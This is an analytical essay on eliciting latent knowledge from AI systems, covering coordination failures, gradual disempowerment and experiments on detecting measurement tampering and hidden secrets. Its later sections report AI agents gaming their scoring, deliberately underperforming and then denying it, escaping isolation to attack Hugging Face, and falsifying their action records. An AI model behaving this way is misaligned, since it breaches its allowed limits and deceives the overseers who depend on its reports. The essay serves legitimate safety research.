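The vault's predictor forecasts everything that affects what the camera shows, so it is the obvious model to examine. In an economy, the relevant facts may be spread across systems that belong to different firms.

Suppose one company runs a museum's cameras and another schedules its guards. The first company's system switches off the cameras for maintenance one weekday each week, and the second company's system gives the guards one weekday off. The museum is unprotected only if the two days coincide. Both systems have chosen Tuesday, but neither has access to the other's schedule. If the museum asks whether it is always protected, each system can honestly answer that there is an 80% chance.

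Asking each system for its day would reveal the problem. But with thousands of systems, somebody has to know which answers to combine. The museum could train another model on both companies' records. If that model learned that nobody guards the museum on Tuesdays, a solution to ELK could elicit that knowledge. But the companies would first have to share their records, which rivals often have good reasons not to do.

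Christiano and colleagues allow for a planner that contains several learned models, and say they would care about ELK for each one. All those models still belong to one developer, who can inspect and retrain them. An investor or a regulator usually doesn't have that kind of access to a factory's systems.

A deliberate plot is easier to uncover than a coincidence, because at least one system has to know its own part in it. An honest reporter attached to one of the machines that sabotage the sensor networks in the 2021 story could reveal the weakness that machine had left, even if the machine didn't know who would use it or when. That would make many of the story's later events much harder to bring about.

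It might also help to question systems separately. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues mention a result from computer science that a weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two powerful "provers" that can't communicate than by questioning one alone. Neither prover knows what the other has been asked, so they struggle to keep a false story consistent. They use this as an analogy for comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs, not as a plan for auditing an economy. In a production web, the systems negotiate with each other constantly, so they might be able to agree on a story.

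### Honest auditors without power

An honest reporter would help most with the automated watchdogs of the 2021 story, which either always raise the alarm or never do. Christiano told Critch that aligned watchdogs would explain the risks as well as they could, including how the sensors were likely to fail, and would recommend policies to prevent it. A reporter that answers only plain questions wouldn't recommend policies, but it could tell people whether a factory makes weapons, which would give them a starting point.

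They would still need the power to act on the answer. In Critch's version with automated banks, governments demand regular, detailed reports on the companies' spending and how it benefits society. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too, or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This could happen even if all the reports were accurate. The courts can't do much either, because under the story's competition law they judge companies by how consumers fare, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

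Accurate information can also be used to gain power. In a faster version of the story, automated organisations run anonymous news sites and publish true information about human companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to do business with the automated organisations. An honest reporter would confirm that an article is true, so a reader would also have to ask who selected the information and why.

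Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. One country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, in the other officials retaliate because their instructions require it, and everyone dies in both. An honest reporter might reveal uncertainty that the system omitted from its warning, which could prevent the war in some cases. But if the system has no such uncertainty, the reporter will confirm the false alarm. The reporter also doesn't remove the mutual threats that turn one error into a war.

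The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) covers failures in agent interaction and failures in governance practices under separate headings. The separation makes sense because a regulator with honest agents may still lack access, authority or time. The paper also considers general-purpose agents taking part in governance shared among several bodies.

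### No obvious moment to ask

The vault's owner asks about the diamond before the system carries out the plan, but in the stories there is no single plan to approve or reject. Suppose that each year a company gives AI systems 5% of the decisions people still make. Every January the board asks whether people will make nearly as many decisions next year as they do now, and the truthful answer is always yes. After 20 years, people make about 36% of the decisions they made at the start.

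The board could have learned this in the first year by asking what share of the decisions people would be making in 20 years, provided the model forecasts that far ahead. A question can therefore reveal slow change if it compares a fixed starting point with a distant enough date. The board still has to decide how much change is too much, which a factual answer can't settle. It may keep postponing that decision because no single year looks much worse than the last.

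Christiano and colleagues discuss a smaller case of gradual change. Over a minute, somebody secretly replaces a chair, one tiny piece at a time, with parts that look identical. It is debatable whether it is still the same chair, but it is clearly false that nothing has happened to it. Similarly, a reporter wouldn't need to settle whether a company is still "under human control". It would only need to report that the people who used to make the decisions no longer do.

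*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that such change could be dangerous even without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated seizure of power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens and people lose influence. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, for example when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law.

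A citizen in such a society could learn from an honest reporter that strikes no longer work and that the government gets most of its revenue from automated firms. This knowledge wouldn't restore the citizen's bargaining power. It would have been much more useful twenty years earlier, when people could still use their votes and their labour to demand something in return.

Shulman's reply to Critch also applies here: if honest advisers forecast where things are heading, people can act while they still have power. The reply is convincing when the forecast is extinction, because almost everyone wants to avoid that. It is weaker when people expect to become richer as they lose influence, since many may accept the trade or at least put off opposing it.

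### Whether low cost answers competition

The vault's owner has no rivals, but competition still enters the ELK report through the requirement that a solution use only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark, the unsafe method it would replace. Christiano and colleagues say they want to "remove the economic incentives to take risky actions" even if incomprehensible models turn out to be extremely useful. They think a worst-case solution would make survival significantly more likely if AI progress is fast or humanity's response is uncoordinated. When they discuss how people might delegate decisions to later versions of themselves, they also prioritize keeping cautious people competitive, so that those people don't become irrelevant.

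The earlier example of two companies shows how this could work. Suppose the original disaster still costs each company 100, and an honest reporter lets a company keep its system running while avoiding the plans that add to the risk. If the reporter costs 1, the company earns 7, which is better than earning 8 and adding 5 to its expected loss. It therefore installs the reporter without any agreement, whatever its rival does. If the reporter costs 6, the company would earn only 2, which is less than the 3 it nets without the reporter, so it doesn't install it.

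If 100 companies each add a tenth of a percentage point of risk, a company that avoids adding its share lowers the total by only 0.1 points, so it won't spend more on safety than that reduction is worth to it. The more competitors there are, the cheaper the safe method has to be. This is a good argument for the strict standard. It also answers the objection that the vault example leaves out races in which careful developers lose, because a cheap enough solution would spread without a treaty.

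Besides requiring computation, honesty can cost a model's owner money. The vault's owner loses nothing by rejecting the plan that slides a picture in front of the camera, because the picture is worthless to the owner. But a factory owner whose system has falsified an audit may be profiting from the deception. Even if the reporter costs almost nothing to run, acting on its answer would cost the owner that profit. The investors want the answer, but they don't control the model.

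An owner may also knowingly make a choice that is bad for everyone else. Critch quotes Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, on a businessman for whom AI creates the option "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob prefers this future to one where his business does less well, although it is worse for the rest of the world, and he isn't deceived about anything he would need to know.

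Governments could require firms to let investors and inspectors question their systems. A cheap reporter would make such a rule easier to introduce, since firms could no longer say that compliance would ruin them. It would also make cheating easier to detect. Somebody would still have to pass and enforce the rule, and other countries might attract business by not having one.

Christiano and colleagues trace every counterexample back to an AI that "deliberately" takes control from humanity, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the diamond is a toy problem unrelated to the danger. But this doesn't show that every form of disempowerment involves a failure of ELK, because "deliberately" excludes the cases that worry Kulveit and colleagues most, in which no system has to intend the result.

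The defence is strong for the 2021 story, where the machines hide something at almost every important step, from the first false audits to the seizure of the cameras. A cheap, honest reporter would give people the evidence they lack while they can still shut the factories down. The defence is weaker for Part I of the 2019 story, where companies profit from manipulation and from capturing regulators, so some of the people who could ask the right question make money from what it would expose.

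## Tests of whether models reveal that a measurement is false

All of this assumes that somebody can build an honest reporter. Since 2023, researchers have tried parts of this task on language models, using small artificial cases where the researchers know the truth. Evaluators have also caught capable AI systems gaming their own scores, and have examined the systems' reasoning and answers to see what the systems knew.

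### What a test needs

A test needs a measurement that can give a false result, and a true answer that the experimenters know but withhold from the method they are testing. If the method had access to the true answer, the test would only show that a model can copy correct labels, which doesn't help the vault's owner, who has none. The experimenters therefore train the method using only what the owner would know, then check its results against the true answer.

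The method may use the measurements and the model's internals. As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations, usually without changing the model, to detect some property of the input. Most probes multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results to get a score. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 5, and the weights were 3 and −1, the score would be 2 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 1.

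A probe is about the simplest kind of reporter, and it has the same weakness as more elaborate ones. Researchers can train it only on cases where they trust the labels. In those cases the diamond is there whenever the measurements look good, so the probe may learn to detect either the diamond, like a direct translator, or good measurements, much like a human simulator.

Many of these experiments use AUROC, which in a test for tampering is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen real success a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

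### The vault in code

The code version of the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* follows this plan. Each case is a short Python program in which a protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. Three checks then test the shine of the contents, their hardness, and the vault's printed description. In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The protector has altered the shine and description checks so that they always give the result a diamond would, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

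The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for these actions by hand. With easy actions alone, the checks never pass when the diamond is gone, so the 5,000 programs that use only these form a trusted set. Another 20,000 programs also use hard actions. Every check passes in 10,000 of them, but in 2,000 of those the diamond is gone. All the checks fail in another 7,000 programs, and they disagree in the remaining 3,000. The task is to find the 2,000 fakes among the 10,000 programs that pass, without any labels that identify them.

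The researchers first trained a small language model, which corresponds to the vault's predictor, to predict the results of the checks from the text of the program. The technique they found most promising uses the 3,000 programs whose checks disagree, because a disagreement suggests that something falsified one check but not the others. They trained a probe to tell these programs from the trusted ones and applied it to the programs that pass every check. They hoped that the model's internal representations would be similar whether tampering had falsified every check or only some.

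This probe reached an AUROC of 0.93. The researchers guessed that fakes would look stranger than real successes, so they trained another probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, and it reached 0.91. As a comparison, they also trained a probe on the true labels, which a real owner wouldn't have. They write in one passage that no technique comes close to this ideal probe, but in another that four techniques nearly match it. Either way, the probes detected something that the checks had missed.

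To use such a probe, an owner must choose a cut-off score. The researchers estimated one that should let 5% of fakes through, and 3.8% got through with the better probe. At that rate, 76 of the 2,000 fakes would pass. This might be tolerable for filtering a fixed batch of programs, but a planner that searches for whatever passes, as in the three-plan example, could choose among those 76. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* doesn't test this, because nothing in its experiments tries to evade the detector.

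The techniques did worse on three other datasets:

- GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target, which sometimes plans to deceive an auditor. The best probe beat simple baselines but was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked the fakes above the real successes.
- In an artificial puzzle about editing texts, the best probe again beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe with the true labels.
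- The last dataset asks whether a computer program is correct or merely passes its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one gets 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 right. No technique beat the simplest baselines.

The researchers couldn't tell whether these failures came from the techniques or from the datasets. In the last two datasets, a failed attempt at tampering doesn't leave strong evidence, so their favourite technique has little evidence to use. The models were also bad at predicting the test results. Even apart from these problems, the researchers expected their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases of tampering.

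Even the success with the vault is hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the model predicted the checks almost as well as before, and the techniques caught about as many fakes. This hints that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than its knowledge of Python. The owner of a real vault would want to know that the predictor has worked out what happened to the diamond. A probe that picks up patterns typical of tampering could still be useful, but it might stop working when a new trick leaves different patterns.

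### How planted tampering differs from the original problem

The most obvious difference from the 2021 problem is that researchers planted the discrepancies. No AI system had to invent a trick or had anything to gain from one. The researchers wrote every hard action, so human concepts cover all of them, whereas the ELK report's main concern is tampering that no human concept covers.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* also aims at an easier target than the worst-case standard. The researchers think a reliable detector would solve narrow elicitation in nearly all typical cases, as long as people can measure the outcome well when nobody tampers. They give two reasons why tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden facts. First, if an AI system manages to hack only one of two cameras, the pictures conflict. Second, when tampering makes the measurements agree, they agree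 for a different reason than usual, which is also the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection.

The researchers discuss limits to both reasons. Some tampering might never leave evidence, even when it fails. If a thief is also attacking the cameras, signs of interference don't reveal whether an AI system is protecting the cameras or has hacked them. Detecting tampering also helps only with concrete results that appear soon. It could expose a power-plant operator who secretly buys electricity instead of generating it, but not a researcher who deliberately produces mediocre ideas that nobody else can judge.

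The story dataset also differs from the real problem in that anyone could solve it by asking GPT-4. Its "truth" is GPT-4's answer to a direct question about whether the company really has the money. The researchers expected asking the model directly to fail when it understands more than people do. Language models learn from text that contains many examples of what people believe about diamonds but no answers that required superhuman understanding, so a model might report what people would think.

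### Alice, Bob and the truth in the middle layers

Four months later, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe could find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the question and make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob.

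For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 36 + 25 = 61 for Alice and 36 + 25 = 71 for Bob. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers for Bob based on whether the city's longitude is above zero. The researchers wanted the mistakes to be somewhat plausible rather than random, though the models had difficulty learning some of them.

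In the main experiment, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions, none of which contained Bob's name, and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one, and the test on Bob's questions shows which it learned.

The researchers measured success by the share of a gap that a probe closes:

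share = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of 0.53 is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 is the score of one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes about three-quarters of the gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it closed 89%. So the models usually still represented the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one, and a simple probe could find it without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

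But the result depends on which layer the researchers probe. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using only the trusted questions to choose a layer, taking the earliest one whose probe does nearly as well as the best probe. This rule worked here, but other models may encode their knowledge in different layers.

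They also tested probes that need no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to about one. This method could learn from hard questions that nobody can label, but adding those questions made it worse. It closed 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on easy questions alone and only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. For one of the models, varying the wording of the questions reduced the figure from 67% to about zero. A probe trained with labels on pairs of opposite answers held up much better, falling only from 87% to 83%.

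An anomaly detector also did well. The researchers recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new set of outputs was from that normal range. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. They did clearly worse on three datasets where the model behaved similarly for both names, which suggests that they responded to the change in behaviour and not only to the name Bob.

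These experiments and the code vault differ from the 2021 problem in different ways. The quirky models learned in fine-tuning to give correct answers for Alice, so they could already output the truth. The predictor in the 2021 problem learns only to forecast video, and may never have needed to compute an answer to a question about diamonds. The code vault's predictor, by contrast, was never trained on the true labels for the hard cases. Mallen and colleagues point out that this makes the benchmark less like supervising a capable model that knows the truth. Neither test uses a model that clearly has the knowledge but was never trained to report it.

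### Models trained to keep a secret

Language models can now discuss what they know, so later experiments also tried to get the information out by talking to them. In May 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). They could recover the word both from the model's text and from its internals.

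A larger study five months later was less favorable to the internal methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One family again hides a word, such as "gold". Another follows a coded instruction and refuses to reveal it. The third gives advice suited to either a man or a woman, depending on the model, while denying that it knows the user's gender.

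The examiner was a smaller language model, chosen to simulate a future in which overseers are weaker than the systems they check. It read a conversation with the secret-keeper, along with any extra information a technique provided, and then guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the coded instruction. The researchers compared how well it guessed with and without the extra information.

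Some of the techniques read the model's internals. The logit lens turns activations from an intermediate layer into the words the model would most likely produce if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into a smaller number of active features that people can often describe. For instance, when the model for female users refused to reveal what it had learned, these tools sometimes showed strong signs of words associated with women. Other techniques used only the model's input and output text.

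When the examiner asked directly, the best text-only techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instruction. Internal tools also helped in both cases, but less. For the secret word, nearly every technique failed in the standard test, although combining techniques notably improved the results.

Cywiński and colleagues say the internal tools are weak because a model can refuse a question without using the secret. If the word "gold" plays no part in computing a refusal, no tool can find it there. The same limit applies to a reporter, which can read only what the model computes for the case at hand. The vault's predictor is better in this respect, because it must account for a false picture to forecast the video correctly.

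The researchers also corrected a mistake that matters for every experiment with planted knowledge. In an earlier draft, they had trained the word and gender models almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even when the question had nothing to do with it, and made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, much of the apparent success disappeared. Knowledge that a model acquires gradually, over long and varied training, may be even harder to find.

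The text-only techniques have a different limitation as evidence about ELK. They worked because the models already connected the secret with ordinary words and had only learned not to say them. A predictor that represents a theft in concepts unlike ours has no such words to withhold, so the right conversation wouldn't reveal the theft. The researchers also warn that a person might discover these secrets just by talking to the models for longer, so it isn't clear that special methods were necessary.

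*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an extra persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas earlier methods trained a separate decoder to interpret the model's activations. It draws on evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. The persona may therefore have better access to what the model knows, but it still needs training examples. If people supply the right answers for those examples, the persona may learn to report what people would accept instead of what the model knows.

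*MechELK* (2026) tests a method that uses sparse autoencoders on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt language models to repeat popular falsehoods. Nobody planted these falsehoods, so they are more natural than Bob's mistakes, but people still know the right answers. *MechELK* also measures how often the method reports hidden knowledge where there is none, because such false alarms would lead an owner to reject good plans. But it describes the quirky data as 1,200 factual questions, which doesn't match the 12 datasets that Mallen and colleagues built, so its results may not be comparable with theirs.

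### Systems that gamed their own scoring

In 2025, evaluators began to find discrepancies that nobody had planted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks by exploiting the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some changed the tests, and others got hold of the scorer's reference answer. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear.

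Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. The models showed awareness that users didn't want such behaviour, and they disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small independent check of five models, likewise found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring the most, often despite explicit instructions not to.

A disavowal is weak evidence of honesty, though, because it shows that the model can predict what people would approve of, which a human simulator does well. An honest reporter would have to say whether the model cheated in a particular run, and the evidence that models do this is mixed at best. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

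The models' written reasoning has often been more informative than their answers. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they act. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received clues to the answers. If a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it was using one. This is encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviour that a model can produce without writing anything down. The vault's predictor, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, doesn't write out its reasoning.

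According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies and wants investigators to find out which motives drove the incidents and how training produced those motives.

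### Agents that tried to falsify their own records

The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, and each agent was supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents were trying to do.

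Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. Within hours, the group had found a general way to produce the required answers without doing the work. But they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they got their answers. They spent much of their later effort trying to fool this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

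So the agents treated the record of their actions as something to make look right, much as the vault's search treats the camera. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record. In 96 of the records, about 7%, the investigators found that an agent had successfully falsified part of what it appeared to have done. Every case they noticed was a small, obvious test. They couldn't rule out better falsifications, because a good enough one would leave no sign in the record.

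The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. They showed no interest in disguising this reasoning. One of them wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR wasn't sure why they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading them.

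This is encouraging, because investigators could see what the agents knew even where the record of their actions was false. But it may not last if developers start to reward good-looking reasoning, since models would then have a reason to make their reasoning look right too. The agents were also wrong about a central fact, because the check they worked so hard to fool didn't exist. Reading their reasoning reveals what they believe, but people still have to compare those beliefs with the facts.

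As in the 2021 story, the investigators had to depend on AI systems to inspect other AI systems. They had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the agents it used had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

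The investigators also could not ask the main model what it had done, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it after the incident. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so the evidence about what the agents knew comes from their reasoning and messages at the time.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one critic blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms for access. The discussion also mentions an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Hundreds of other agents reached the same judgement but disregarded it, so the refusal shows that at least one agent could act on it.

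### Faults that people can check

Training models to admit cheating can penalise true confessions. Suppose developers review 100 completed jobs, and the model cheated in 18 of them. Reviewers noticed the cheating in 10 of those jobs. In another 5 they would miss it but could confirm it once they knew where to look, and in the last 3 they couldn't confirm it even then. The other 82 jobs are honest. If the developers reward confessions that reviewers can confirm and penalise the rest as false alarms, the model is penalised for confessing truthfully in those 3 jobs.

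| | Confesses to whatever it did | Confesses to what reviewers can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cheats that reviewers noticed | 10 confessions | 10 confessions |
| 5 cheats they can confirm once told | 5 confessions | 5 confessions |
| 3 cheats they can't confirm | 3 confessions | None |
| 82 honest jobs | None | None |
| Jobs marked correct by reviewers | 97 | 100 |

Training on confessions would still be worthwhile, since it reveals 5 cheats that people would have missed. But the model that admits only what people can confirm scores better, and a perfect record of admissions wouldn't reveal the other 3 cheats. If the developers ignored confessions they couldn't confirm, the two models would score the same, and the developers still couldn't tell which one they had trained.

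Known cases of cheating include only those that someone could recognise. METR could write about the models that gamed its tasks because somebody could recognise what they had done. If a model cheated in a way that no one could recognise, the data would record it as a success. When a model admits to cheating that people can recognise, it passes a test on which an honest model and a model that predicts human judgement well would give the same answer.

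Researchers can get closer to the hard case by training a method on labels from people who know less and testing it against answers from people who know more. The code vault and the quirky models do something similar by training on easy cases and testing on hard ones. Failures on these tests are informative, because a probe that can't find tampering its own designers planted shouldn't be relied on to find tampering that a capable system has invented. Success is less informative, because somebody understood every hard case in the test, and a reporter that imitates that person could also pass.

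The Redwood researchers suggested a stronger experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They would train an AI system with rewards for good measurements, rather than write the tricks by hand, and use a detector to discourage it from tampering. In the code vault, such a system might invent tricks that nobody had written down, and training would reward it for finding ones that the detector misses. The experimenters could still check the list for a diamond after every run, so they would learn whether a detection method still works when a system is searching for its weaknesses, at least for thefts that are visible in the list.
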